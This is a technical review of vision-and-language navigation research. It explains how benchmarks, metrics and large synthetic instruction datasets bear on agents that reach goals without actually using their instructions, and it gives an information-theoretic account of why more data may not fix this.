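# Scaling Synthetic Navigation Data Versus Targeted Remedies for Agents That Ignore Instructions

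## The navigation task and how agents succeed without the instruction

Vision-and-language navigation (VLN) is the task of moving through a building from camera images by following a written instruction. The agent, a program that stands in for a robot, has no map, only the text and the view from its current position. It picks one move at a time until it declares that it has arrived. Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) named the task in *Vision-and-Language Navigation* and built its first benchmark from photographs of real buildings. Their neural network reached the goal in 20.4% of test episodes, against 86.4% for people. The gap has since largely closed in simulation. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates above 85% for the best systems in simulated buildings that were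 absent from training.

Such a figure measures how often agents arrive, but not whether they arrived because of the instruction. In the field's first years, researchers already found agents that did surprisingly well while using little of the text.

### One episode

In an invented example, an agent stands in the entrance hall of a two-storey house with the instruction "Climb the stairs and turn right. Walk past the bathroom and stop beside the bed." It can go to the porch, the living room, the kitchen or the foot of the stairs, or it can stop where it is. *A New Path* (Kamath, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) also gives five as the average number of choices per step, including stopping.

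The correct route runs from the hall to the foot of the stairs, then halfway up, then to the landing. A corridor leads left and right from the landing, with a bedroom at each end. The agent should go right, pass the bathroom and stop by the bed. The route has five moves of 2 metres each, 10 metres in all.

Suppose training has left the agent with a habit of taking the stairs if there are any, continuing to the nearest bedroom, and stopping. It reaches the landing without using the instruction. It needs the instruction only there, for the word "right", and if it guesses instead, it will be correct about half the time.

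### Fixed graphs, free movement and the four benchmarks

The original version of the task represents each building as a graph. Anderson and colleagues took 10,800 panoramas from 90 buildings, with camera positions about 2.25 metres apart, and linked two positions wherever a robot could travel between them. An agent moves by selecting a neighbouring position and appearing there, so it cannot collide with furniture. The average position has only 4.1 neighbours, and Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Are You Looking?* that having so few exits helps the agent. For example, if the instruction is to turn left at the couch and the graph has only one exit on the left, the agent does not need to find the couch.

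In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) removed the graph by moving the existing routes into a simulator where the agent can stand anywhere on the floor. The agent can go forward 0.25 metres, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stop. A route of four to six hops on the graph became one of about 56 actions. The graph had also been helping agents reach the goal. On the graph, an agent that picked a random heading and walked straight on reached the goal in 16.3% of episodes in new buildings. A similar agent with free movement succeeded in about 3%, because it kept getting stuck on obstacles.

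Most of the evidence on shortcuts comes from four benchmarks: Room-to-Room (R2R), Room-across-Room (RxR), and their continuous versions, R2R-CE and RxR-CE, which allow free movement. The R2R figures below come from Anderson and colleagues, and the RxR figures come from *Room-Across-Room* (Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020). The figures for the continuous versions come from *ETPNav* (2023) and *ETP-R1* (2025), except the size of the RxR-CE validation set, which comes from *Constraint-Aware Zero-Shot Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2024).

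| Benchmark | Movement | Size | Words per instruction | Average route | Route shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | Graph | 7,189 routes, 21,567 English instructions | 29 | 10 m | Shortest path |
| RxR | Graph | 16,522 routes, 126,069 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu | 78 | 14.9 m | 44.5% are not shortest paths |
| R2R-CE | Free | 5,611 routes, about three English instructions each | 32 | 9.89 m | Shortest path |
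| RxR-CE | Free | 3,669 episodes in the unseen validation set; same three languages | 120 | 15.23 m | Often not the shortest path |

The difference between 78 words for RxR and 120 for RxR-CE probably reflects different ways of counting. Ku and colleagues' averages range from 56 words in Telugu to 129 in American English. The agent's body also differs between the two continuous benchmarks. In R2R-CE, it has a radius of 0.10 metres and can slide along obstacles, while in RxR-CE it has a radius of 0.18 metres and stops when it collides with something. A lower score on RxR-CE therefore cannot be attributed to harder language alone.

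The shape of the routes matters most for whether agents can succeed without the instruction. Anderson and colleagues chose pairs of start and goal positions, mostly in different rooms, and took the shortest path between them. They told annotators that a follower need not keep to the path as long as it reached the goal. Ku and colleagues worried that agents could do well on such routes while mostly ignoring the language, and built RxR to make that harder. They sampled a sequence of up to five rooms, found the shortest path through those rooms in that order, and favoured indirect routes. Route lengths also vary widely, so an agent is less likely to succeed by walking a fixed number of steps and stopping. People following the RxR instructions still reached the goal 93.9% of the time.

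### What the scores measure

Researchers usually report separate scores for new routes in the training buildings ("seen") and routes in buildings not in the training data ("unseen environments"). R2R has 61 training buildings and 11 for unseen validation.

Success rate (SR) is the share of episodes in which the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal. In the example house, an agent that stops in the corridor outside the bathroom, 2 metres short of the bed, succeeds. Oracle success only requires the agent to come within 3 metres of the goal at some point, wherever it stops, so an agent that explores the whole upper floor will achieve it.

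SPL is success weighted by path length. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) proposed it as the main measure for navigation. For one episode,

SPL = S × (shortest distance) / max(distance walked, shortest distance),

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that guesses "right" on the landing walks 10 metres and scores 1, the same as an agent that read every word. Suppose instead that it has a habit of looking into every room before it stops, visits the left-hand bedroom, comes back and ends in the right-hand one. It has walked 18 metres and scores 10/18, or 0.56. The proposal of 2018 described an average of 0.5 as a good level in unfamiliar buildings.

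These three measures depend on the goal and, for SPL, on distance. Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW) compares the whole path. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, match the positions on the agent's path to those on the reference path, in order, so that the total distance D between matched positions is as small as possible. The score is then

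nDTW = exp(−D / (n × 3 m)),

where n is the number of positions on the reference path. Let the agent turn left on the landing. Its first four positions coincide with the reference, the fifth is 4 metres off and the last 8 metres off, so D is 12 and n is 6. The result is exp(−12/18), about 0.51. This agent got the one decisive word wrong and finished in the wrong bedroom, yet its score is close to the averages of 54% to 58% that Ilharco and colleagues reported for their trained agents on R2R.

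Ku and colleagues' baseline shows the same thing on real routes. They gave an agent the correct first step and then had it walk straight on for the average number of steps. In unseen R2R buildings, it scored 27.2% SR, 25.7% SPL and 52.6% nDTW. On RxR, the same method scored 13.7%, 7.5% and 25.9%. Taking the first step from the answer gives the baseline a slight unfair advantage. Still, one correct decision out of about five was enough on R2R to beat the 21.8% SR of Anderson and colleagues' trained network in the same buildings.

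The score to trust therefore depends on the benchmark. *ETP-R1* prioritizes SR and SPL on R2R-CE, and nDTW and SDTW on RxR-CE. SDTW is nDTW with failed episodes set to zero. *Fine-Grained Instruction-Guided Graph Reasoning for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) omits SPL for RxR, which is reasonable because RxR routes are on average 27.4% longer than the shortest path. An agent that follows such a route exactly gets an SPL of 0.78, while one that takes the shortest path to the goal gets 1.

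Even a high nDTW does not show that an agent used the instruction. *NavBind* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent may match the reference path from visual cues or its own movement history, without using the text.

### How agents learn, and two shortcuts

Most agents in this literature start with imitation learning, which raises the probability of the move that the reference trajectory makes at each point. A trajectory is the sequence of positions and views along one route. Imitation learning that uses only reference routes is also called behavioural cloning. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) lets the partly trained agent choose some of the moves, uses a route planner to compute the correct move from wherever it ends up, and adds those cases to the training set, so the agent learns to recover from its own mistakes. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning means training first on a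 large collection, often synthetic, and then on the benchmark's smaller set of human-written instructions.

None of these methods checks why the agent made the correct move. If the view alone predicts the move, the training error is already low, and the instruction can reduce it only slightly. The agent can then learn a language-ignoring shortcut, a way of choosing actions that scores well without depending on the instruction.

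One such shortcut is to memorise the training buildings. An agent that crosses the same landing in many training routes can learn where routes across that landing tend to go. Early results strongly suggested that agents do this. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, trained a version of Anderson and colleagues' network on images without any text. It reached 30.6% success in seen buildings but only 13.3% in unseen ones, below the 16.3% of the agent that walks off in a random direction. Hu and colleagues found a related effect in a model that did receive instructions. With the images blanked out, it scored 29.7% in seen buildings and 31.7% in unseen ones. Image features raised the seen score to 53.3% but lowered the unseen score to 29.0%, so what the model had learned from the images helped only in buildings it knew.

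The other shortcut is an exploration prior, which is what the agent has learned about where routes usually go and end, regardless of the instruction. For example, an agent can learn to go through doorways, to avoid turning left straight after turning right, and to stop in a room after about five moves. Thomason and colleagues found strong regularities of this sort in the action sequences of the R2R training routes, and they carry over to new buildings, which also have doorways and rooms. In Krantz and colleagues' continuous setting, an agent without instructions succeeded in 18% of episodes in seen buildings and 17% in unseen ones, while the same model with instructions succeeded in 20% in unseen buildings.

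The usual test for overfitting compares performance in seen and unseen buildings. It is good at exposing memorisation but nearly useless for detecting reliance on exploration priors, because a very good prior could also produce a high score in unseen buildings.

Agents can also use only part of the text. Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023), in *Which way is 'right'?*, reported that certain top-performing models relied only on the nouns. In the example house, such a model would use only "stairs", "bathroom" and "bed". Those words are enough to get it upstairs, and perhaps to choose the corridor if the bathroom is visible from the landing, but the word "right" would not affect its route.

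### More data or targeted remedies

One response to weak instruction-following has been to train on more data. Kamath and colleagues used 4.2 million synthetic instruction-trajectory pairs from more than 500 buildings, about a hundred times as many pairs as in the human-annotated datasets. A program sampled each route, and a model called an instruction generator wrote the text. On RxR, their agent raised the best nDTW from 71.1 to 79.1 in seen buildings and from 64.6 to 66.8 in the unseen test buildings. They argued that agents lacked examples of spatial, action-oriented language, which text and captioned images from the web could not supply. They did not set out to remove shortcuts.

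Other researchers have tried to remove the shortcut directly with targeted grounding remedies, which are changes to the data, the loss or the model meant to prevent the agent from doing well without using the instruction. "Grounding" means linking the words of an instruction to the things seen and the actions taken. Hahn and colleagues, for instance, followed their finding about nouns with two training methods intended to correct the problem. Such a remedy can work with the same buildings and routes as before, provided that it makes the agent need the instruction to choose its actions.

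The choice between the two strategies depends on whether scale alone removes the shortcut. Scale should probably weaken memorisation, since knowledge of particular houses is less useful when there are hundreds of them and the test houses are new. Its effect on exploration priors is harder to predict, because each added building supplies more examples of words tied to moves and also more examples of where routes usually go. An agent trained on this data could get better at reading the instructions, at guessing the route, or at both, and its success rate would rise in every case.

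Newer models still have this problem. Sun and colleagues examined four vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are pretrained vision-and-language models further trained to output robot actions. The models with higher reported success rates did not necessarily follow the instruction more faithfully.

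## How large synthetic navigation datasets are made

More synthetic data can weaken the shortcut of ignoring instructions only if many of the new examples are hard to get right without reading them. That depends on which buildings are used, where an agent can stand in them, which routes are sampled, and what kind of model writes the instructions. Most dataset builders made these choices to raise success rates in new buildings, and any effect on the shortcut was a by-product.

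Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced the basic recipe in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*. They trained an instruction generator, called a speaker, on R2R's human-written instructions. They then sampled 178,000 new routes in the same training buildings, and the speaker generated one instruction for each. They trained the agent on the human-written and generated data together, then on the human-written data alone because the generated text was noisy. The extra pairs raised a basic agent's success rate in unseen buildings from 19.9% to 24.6%. PREVALENT (2020) used the same buildings but had about 1.07 million instructions, and it became a common supplement to R2R.

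Later datasets used new buildings. Chen, Guhur and colleagues (2022) built AutoVLN in *Learning from Unlabeled 3D Environments for Vision-and-Language Navigation*. Kamath and colleagues built Marky-Gibson, which supplied most of their 4.2 million pairs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built ScaleVLN, which has 4.9 million pairs, in *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation*.

### Buildings and positions

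R2R and RxR are set in Matterport3D, a collection of 90 scanned buildings. Synthetic datasets add buildings from two larger collections, Gibson with 572 and HM3D with 1,000. HM3D includes multi-storey homes, shops and offices, and 900 of its buildings are public. AutoVLN uses all 900, and Marky-Gibson uses 491 buildings from Gibson. ScaleVLN combines the same 491 with 800 from HM3D, for more than 150,000 square metres of walkable floor, compared with about 20,000 in the Matterport3D training buildings.

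Before a program can sample routes, each building needs a navigation graph. People checked the Matterport3D graphs by eye, which is impractical for hundreds of buildings. AutoVLN's program drops 20,000 random points into a building and keeps points at least 2 metres apart. It links two of them if the walking distance is under 3 metres and the view between them is reasonably open. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a network on the Matterport3D graphs to recognise walkable directions in a panorama, and combined its predictions with the obstacles in the 3D model. In held-out Matterport3D buildings, about 70% of the links this method produced matched the human-checked graph, and it recovered 71% of that graph's links. For ScaleVLN, Wang and colleagues scattered far more points than they needed, merged those within about a metre of each other, joined points up to 5 metres apart, and then repaired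 the graph until every link was passable.

The method used to build the navigation graphs affected how well agents performed. The ScaleVLN paper reports that 29% of the links in AutoVLN's graphs pass through obstacles, and that ScaleVLN's graphs have about three times as many positions per square metre. The researchers pretrained the same agent on routes from 800 HM3D buildings, once with each type of graph. With AutoVLN's graphs, the agent reached 72.8% success in unseen R2R buildings, no better than the 72.9% it reached without the new buildings. With ScaleVLN's graphs, it reached 76.0%. The researchers suspect that AutoVLN's graphs didn't help because the blocked links produce routes that could never occur in the benchmark. However, AutoVLN was designed for instructions that name an object to find, and it did improve results on benchmarks of that type.

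The average position has 4.15 neighbours in Marky-Gibson and 4.55 in ScaleVLN, close to the 4.1 of the original graphs. An agent that guesses therefore has about as many exits to choose from in these buildings as in R2R.

### Routes

Speaker-Follower copied R2R's shortest-path sampling. For ScaleVLN, Wang and colleagues followed PREVALENT and collected every shortest route with three to five intermediate positions, or four to six moves. This produced 2,890,267 routes in the HM3D buildings and 2,051,443 in the Gibson ones. Neighbouring positions in these graphs are 1.41 metres apart on average, so a typical route is roughly 5.6 to 8.5 metres long, a little shorter than R2R's 10 metres.

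AutoVLN's program builds each path backwards from an object, such as a lamp. It finds a position from which the object is close and visible, chooses a starting position four to nine steps away, and takes the shortest path between the two positions.

Kamath and colleagues chose Marky-Gibson's routes differently from those in the other large datasets because RxR's sampling method needs room labels, which Gibson lacks. They picked three random positions in a building and computed the shortest route that visits all three. Each route therefore starts and ends at the two positions furthest apart and passes through the third. They discarded routes longer than 40 metres or 16 steps and kept at most 3,000 per building. The average route has 7.1 steps and is 19.3 metres long, almost twice the average length in R2R.

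The paper gives the number of routes variously as 1.06 million, 1.3 million and 3.2 million. The first figure fits best. The limit of 3,000 routes per building allows at most 1.47 million routes across the 491 buildings, too few for the 3.2 million figure. With one instruction in each of three languages, 1.06 million routes would have about 3.2 million instructions.

### Images

Matterport3D's panoramas are photographs, but the HM3D and Gibson views in ScaleVLN are rendered from 3D meshes. Such renderings often have holes, smears and warped furniture. For ScaleVLN, Wang and colleagues repaired them with an image-generating network trained on pairs of rendered and photographed Matterport3D views. Adding Gibson improved results only when its images were repaired. With repaired HM3D images alone, success in unseen R2R buildings was 76.6%. Adding Gibson's raw renderings lowered it to 76.3%, while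 adding the repaired versions raised it to 78.1%.

Kamath and colleagues used a generative model to counter agents' tendency to overfit to the exact spots where the camera stood. They made 200 variants of each Matterport3D building, in which each panorama had a 50% chance of moving by up to 1.5 metres, and the model painted the view from the new spot. In the more recent *GN0*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues replaced the mesh with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs. They built an automated data pipeline and a simulator on it.

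Better or more varied images do not change which routes the data contain. They may make it harder for an agent to memorise a particular landing, but the agent can use an exploration prior equally well with cleaner images.

### Instructions from small generators

The generator in Speaker-Follower was an LSTM, a small recurrent network that reads the views and moves along a route, then writes the instruction word by word, choosing the most probable next word each time. ScaleVLN used a similar LSTM from 2019, the EnvDrop speaker, also trained on R2R. Wang and colleagues compared it with a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early large language model, and described the instructions from both as low in quality. Agents trained on the LSTM's instructions had a 76.6% success rate, against 75.8% for those trained on GPT-2's.

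In *Less is More* (2021), Wang, Montgomery and colleagues asked volunteers to walk R2R routes in a simulator. The volunteers reached the goal about 42% of the time with instructions from the Speaker-Follower or EnvDrop generators, and 75% of the time with human-written ones. The generated text had the right style, but it often mentioned objects that were not there and confused left with right. An agent trained on such instruction-route pairs has some reason to discount the text, because when "left" is wrong, the usual direction of travel is a better guide to the next move.

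AutoVLN generated instructions with GPT-2, fine-tuned on REVERIE, a benchmark of short instructions that name an object to find. An image model first labelled the objects in every view, and the program merged labels from different viewpoints into 172,000 objects with 3D positions. GPT-2 then received the target object, the other objects nearby and the view at the end of the route, but nothing about the journey there. In the example house, its instruction might be to go to the bedroom and fetch the lamp beside the bed, with no mention of the stairs or the turn on the landing. An agent needs this instruction to know what to look for, but gets no directions for reaching it.

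### How Marky ties instructions to landmarks

Wang and colleagues designed Marky, the generator behind Marky-Gibson, to stop instructions from mentioning objects that aren't there. They attributed the problem to earlier generators receiving too much visual input. A panorama shows everything around a position, while human annotators look at less than 30% of the surroundings and mention only a fraction of what they look at. A generator that receives the whole panorama has little information about which object prompted which word, so it defaults to words that are common in instructions.

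RxR made a solution possible because its annotators had spoken their instructions while moving through the building. The dataset records where they were looking and when they said each word. From 102,000 instructions, a parser extracted 971,000 landmark phrases such as "white couch". To find the matching image for each phrase, the researchers scored it against the frames of the annotator's view:

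score = (similarity of phrase and frame) − (time of phrase − time of frame)²,

with times in seconds. The similarity came from a model trained on 1.8 billion image-text pairs. A further step assumed that annotators mention landmarks in the order in which they see them. On 100 hand-checked instructions, the precision of the matches was 56.5%, compared with 49.6% without the time term and 23.4% with the time term alone. These labels are far from clean, though a final step re-centred each image on its landmark.

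Marky writes an instruction in two stages. An object detector trained on the labelled landmarks scans the panoramas along a new route and picks objects that a person would probably mention, about one per position. The program puts their images into a template that also gives the direction of each object and how to move towards the next, with phrases such as "ahead", "slight right" and "hard left". There are twelve phrases for orientation and twelve for movement, each covering 30 degrees. A multilingual language model then turns the template into fluent English, Hindi or Telugu. While training this model, the researchers sometimes replaced a landmark's image with the phrase for it, so that the model would learn to link each landmark to its mention in the text.

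In the example house, the template takes the word "right" from the geometry of the route, so the language model only has to include it in a sentence. People following Marky's instructions reached the goal on 71% of R2R routes. With instructions from the same type of LSTM generator as in Speaker-Follower, retrained on RxR, they reached it on 58%, so most of the improvement from 42% to 71% came from the larger human dataset and the rest mainly from the landmarks. On the harder RxR routes, people succeeded 62% of the time with Marky's instructions and 78% with human ones.

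Marky describes the landmarks on a route without accounting for the alternatives, so it can write "Leave the room" for a room with several exits. This instruction is accurate but doesn't identify the correct door. An agent trained on it has to choose the door some other way, and may learn a shortcut.

### Instructions from large language models

Newer pipelines use language models, which cover far more words and objects than a generator could learn from R2R or RxR. In *NavRAG*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to describe 861 buildings from the bottom up, starting with objects, then views, positions, functional areas such as a kitchen, and finally the whole house. They wrote 20 user profiles by hand, including a 33-year-old lawyer who does yoga in the living room. For each profile, the model generated 50 requests the person might make in a day. The first version of a request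 could be "Walk to the warm hall and set the wooden table for lunch". The model then searched the house description for a suitable destination and added details from it to the request.

The result was 2.1 million instructions that, like AutoVLN's, name a destination and not a route. The researchers paired each with five shortest paths from different starts, making more than 10 million routes. An agent trained on ScaleVLN's millions of step-by-step instructions had not learned to act on a described destination, and succeeded in only 10.3% of NavRAG's test episodes. The same type of agent trained on NavRAG succeeded in 30.7%, though it had the advantage of training on the test's own style.

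*Unseen from Seen* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead rewrites human data. In its method, RAM, a vision-language model describes each view on a human-annotated route, a language model adds plausible objects to the description, and an image generator renders the new scene. The language model then compares the old and new descriptions and rewrites the instruction to match, varying the landmarks and phrasing. RAM matched or beat ScaleVLN on R2R and REVERIE with about a hundredth as much added data. Because RAM starts from existing routes, it presumably keeps the human data's pattern of turns. If so, it would reduce an agent's reliance on memorised rooms but not on habits about where routes go.

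Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel*, produced a much larger set, SRDF-20M, with 20.4 million instructions. They used R2R to fine-tune a language model that accepts images, then had it describe the HM3D routes from ScaleVLN and 178,270 routes in Matterport3D. They used a navigation agent to pick out instructions that needed rewriting.

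Other recent work adds detail to each instruction. *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) describes a generator that links parts of each instruction to particular views. For *ABot-N1* (2026), a language model split instructions into steps and marked, for each frame, which steps were complete and which was current. This produced about 2.25 million samples for one part of the system and 2.10 million for another, from roughly 30,000 reference routes. That is about 75 samples per route, so each sample is probably a single moment along a route, and the totals are not comparable with counts of instruction-trajectory pairs.

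### Size and vocabulary

Most of the figures below come from Wang and colleagues' comparison of training sets. Those for Speaker-Follower and Marky-Gibson come from Kamath and colleagues, and those for NavRAG from Wang and colleagues.

| Training set | Instructions written by | Environments | Instructions | Distinct words | Words per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | People | 61 | 14,039 | 3,063 | 26 |
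| RxR, English part | People | 60 | 26,464 | 7,249 | 102 |
| Speaker-Follower | LSTM | 61 | 178,000 | – | 21 |
| PREVALENT | Trained generator | 60 | 1,069,620 | 993 | 24 |
| Marky-Matterport, English part | Marky | 60 | 333,777 | 2,231 | 99 |
| AutoVLN | GPT-2 | 900 | 217,703 | 1,696 | 21 |
| Marky-Gibson, three languages | Marky | 491 | 3.2 million | – | 71 |
| ScaleVLN | LSTM | 1,289 | 4,941,710 | 172 | 22 |
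| NavRAG | GPT-4o-mini | 861 | 2,115,019 | – | 29 |
| SRDF-20M | Fine-tuned multimodal model | 860 | 20,417,874 | 10,363 | 24 |

ScaleVLN has 352 times as many instructions as R2R but uses only 172 distinct words, compared with R2R's 3,063. A larger collection of text would normally contain more distinct words, so the generator must have been reusing a small stock of phrases. The comparison is inexact because the papers may count words differently. AutoVLN's figure, for example, excludes words that occur five times or fewer. But no plausible counting rule would close a gap this large.

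Instructions with a small vocabulary can still be useful. The directions for the example house need only common words, such as "left" and "right". An agent could learn from ScaleVLN to obey turns and to recognise stairs, beds and tables. But it cannot learn from that dataset to tell a wicker chair from an office chair, or a pantry from a closet, if the generator calls both by the same name. When two exits differ only in such details, the instruction fits both and the agent falls back on its habits. SRDF-20M has more than three times R2R's vocabulary, so its instructions can at least express such distinctions.

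### Whether the data make an agent need the text

The data need several routes that leave the same place in different directions. If every training route across the landing in the example house turns right, the agent can learn to turn right there from the view alone, however many instructions contain the word "right". If half of the routes turn left, the agent can tell which way to go only from the text.

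R2R's 7,189 routes are spread over 10,800 positions, an average of less than one route per starting position, so an agent that recognises where it is standing will often have seen only one route from there. The synthetic datasets have many more routes per position. AutoVLN averages about six. ScaleVLN averages about 28 if its Gibson graphs are as dense as its HM3D ones, and Speaker-Follower averages about 24 if the training buildings are of average size.

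Even 24 routes per start leave a strong shortcut if most of them take the same exit. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Take the Scenic Route*, using the Speaker-Follower routes. They counted how often the routes took each exit from each position, then built an agent that had only those counts and no instructions. It took the most popular exit at each of five steps, then stopped. In seen buildings it succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 12% for an agent that took five random steps and 66% for Fried and colleagues' trained agent, which had both images and instructions.

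The skew factor measures how unevenly routes are split among the exits from a position. It is the most popular exit's share of the routes divided by the share it would have if all exits were equally popular. If a position has four exits and one takes 70% of the routes, the skew factor is 0.70/0.25, or 2.8. An agent without instructions that always takes that exit is right 70% of the time, compared with 25% if the skew factor were 1.

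Shortest paths cause this skew because they run through corridors and stairs, and because most routes use the exit that leads to most of the house. Collecting every shortest route, as ScaleVLN does, should not remove the skew, since some exits still lead to more goals than others. Marky-Gibson's detours probably help somewhat, but each leg is still a shortest path.

Yu and colleagues replaced the shortest paths with random walks that never return to a position, which brought the skew factor close to 1 at 96% of positions. They then trained otherwise identical agents on the two types of route, with equal amounts of training. Success in seen buildings was about the same, at 53.0% with random walks and 54.0% with shortest paths, but in unseen buildings it was 38.9% with random walks and 33.8% with shortest paths. This is good evidence that the choice of routes matters separately from their number.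 It is weaker evidence that random walks made the agent rely more on the instructions, because the skew was measured in particular buildings and removing it mainly discourages memorising them. The researchers also did not test the trained agents without instructions.

Random walks were hard to use with training methods such as DAgger. These methods normally take the correct move from the shortest path to the goal, which makes no sense when the reference route is not a shortest path. Kamath and colleagues later solved this by sending the agent back to the nearest point on the reference route, so the problem is no longer a reason to avoid indirect routes.

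An agent can also decide when to stop based on the instruction or out of habit. ScaleVLN's exhaustive sampling helps here because the data contain both six-move shortest routes and their first four moves, which are also shortest routes. After the fourth move, the agent needs the instruction to know whether to stop or go on. But every route has four to six moves, and an agent can learn that range without reading the instructions.

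The number of instructions per route has a different effect. Speaker-Follower and ScaleVLN have one, Marky-Gibson has one in each language, PREVALENT has six, and SRDF-20M has six for most routes and twelve for those in Matterport3D. Additional wordings of the same route give an agent more language to learn from but don't change the correct moves, so an agent that ignores the text is penalized no more than before. More wordings can still raise scores. Wang and colleagues found that going from one to six of their instructions per Matterport3D route raised success in unseen buildings from 73.9% to 76.9%, while twelve added almost nothing more. With PREVALENT's instructions, going from one to six added only one percentage point. NavRAG instead has five routes for each instruction. The same sentence then requires different moves from different starts, so an agent cannot learn a fixed sequence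 of turns for it and has to relate the words to what it sees.

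## What theory says more data can change

When routes in a training set leave the same place by different exits, an agent has some reason to use its instructions. Information theory can measure the strength of that reason, which does not depend on how many routes the set contains.

### What an instruction is worth

Imitation learning commonly scores an agent by log loss. If the agent gave the correct move a probability of q, its loss on that step is −ln q, measured in nats. The loss is close to zero when the agent confidently predicts the correct move, and 0.69 nats when it gives each of two exits a probability of one half.

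Let a be the next move, ℓ the instruction and h the history, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far in the episode. A predictor that sees only the history has an average loss of

H(a | h) + D.

The first term, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about the move that remains for someone who knows the history. D measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true frequencies, and it is never negative. The best predictor matches the frequencies exactly, so D is zero and the loss is H(a | h). By the same reasoning, the best predictor that also sees the instruction has a loss of H(a | h, ℓ). The difference is

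H(a | h) − H(a | h, ℓ) = I(a; ℓ | h),

the conditional mutual information between the move and the instruction, given the history. An ideal learner can lower its loss by this much, and no more, by using the text.

*From Association to Decision Value* (Serikbayev, Basit and Shafique, 2026) gives the same derivation for a robot choosing its first turn towards a goal. The result also depends less on log loss than it appears to. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) considers every way of measuring the benefit of extra information as a drop in expected loss, and requires that merely re-describing the outcomes not increase the benefit. With three or more possible outcomes, only conditional mutual information meets this requirement, up to a constant factor.

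This quantity depends on how a program samples the routes and how a model writes the instructions. Drawing ten times as many samples from the same distribution does not change it. The extra samples also improve the predictor that ignores the text, and so sharpen the exploration prior, because the predictor can estimate the frequencies more accurately. If 60% of routes take a certain exit, an estimate from 25 routes will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, and one from 2,500 routes by about 1 point.

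### A fork with three exits

Take an invented hall with three exits, which 60%, 30% and 10% of routes use. An agent that knows only these frequencies has an average loss of

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats.

If every instruction correctly identifies the exit, the loss with the text is zero, so the instruction is worth the full 0.90 nats.

If half of the instructions instead name an exit drawn at random from the same frequencies, and nothing marks which half, an instruction that names the rarest exit is right 55% of the time and one that names the most common exit is right 80% of the time. The average loss with the text rises to 0.70 nats, so the instruction now reduces the loss by about 0.20 nats. Only 27% of all instructions are wrong, because many of the random ones are right by chance. But the agent has to hedge on every instruction, which removes more than three-quarters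 of the incentive.

At this noise level, the agent's best guess is still to go where the instruction says. Once more than two-thirds of the instructions are random, an agent told to take the rarest exit does better by taking the most common one, and ignoring the text is the correct response to the training data.

Most steps of a route offer no real choice. If only one step in five is a fork, the average gain per step is a fifth of the figures above.

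| Exits used | Instructions | Worth at the fork (nats) | Average per step (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | All correct | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | Half random | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | All correct | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| One third each | All correct | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| One third each | Half random | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Any | Correct, but fit every exit | 0 | 0 |

A small improvement in loss can accompany a large change in behaviour. On routes with two forks like the first one in the table, an agent that always takes the most common exit gets 36% of routes right (0.6 × 0.6), while one that follows correct instructions gets them all right. Yet their losses differ by only 0.18 nats per step on average, and training optimizes only the loss.

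### When the scene predicts the instruction

The value of an instruction also cannot exceed H(ℓ | h), the uncertainty about the instruction itself, because an instruction the agent could have guessed from the scene adds nothing. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this bound to robot arms. A recording of an arm opening a drawer has many camera frames but only one instruction, and almost any frame showing the drawer implies that instruction, so a model that uses only the images has nearly the same loss as one that also uses the text.

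*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same type of vision-language-action model with and without instructions. On 24 tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the model with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the model without them 44.6%. The paper repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a benchmark with four groups of tasks. In three groups, each scene goes with a single task, and the model without instructions scored between 86.0% and 99.6%, close to the model with instructions. In the fourth, the same arrangement of objects serves several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, and the model without instructions scored 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the model with them.

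These results fit the theory well, since the conditions differed in whether the instruction added information to the scene. Lian and colleagues go further and argue that when the mutual information vanishes, ordinary imitation learning cannot teach a model to depend on the instruction. That is true when it is exactly zero, but their own figures show that a model can learn to depend on instructions even when they reduce the loss only modestly. On two large sets of real robot recordings, the training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, which they call comparable. In a simulator that neither model had trained on, the model without instructions had almost no success, while an ordinary model with instructions reached a success rate of 55.2%.

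In navigation, the scene seldom predicts an instruction's exact wording, so H(ℓ | h) is high. But much of that uncertainty, such as which of several paraphrases the agent receives, doesn't affect the move. The tighter limit is usually H(a | h), which is low wherever most routes go the same way.

### What a larger dataset can change

A larger dataset helps if it also differs from the existing one, most clearly by including new buildings. When an agent has memorised the only route it saw from a position, as it often can in R2R, the history already determines the move and the instruction adds almost no information. In an unfamiliar building, the instruction adds 0.90 nats at a fork like the one above. Training on hundreds of buildings brings the incentive to use the instruction closer to that figure but not above it, because general habits still work in unfamiliar buildings.

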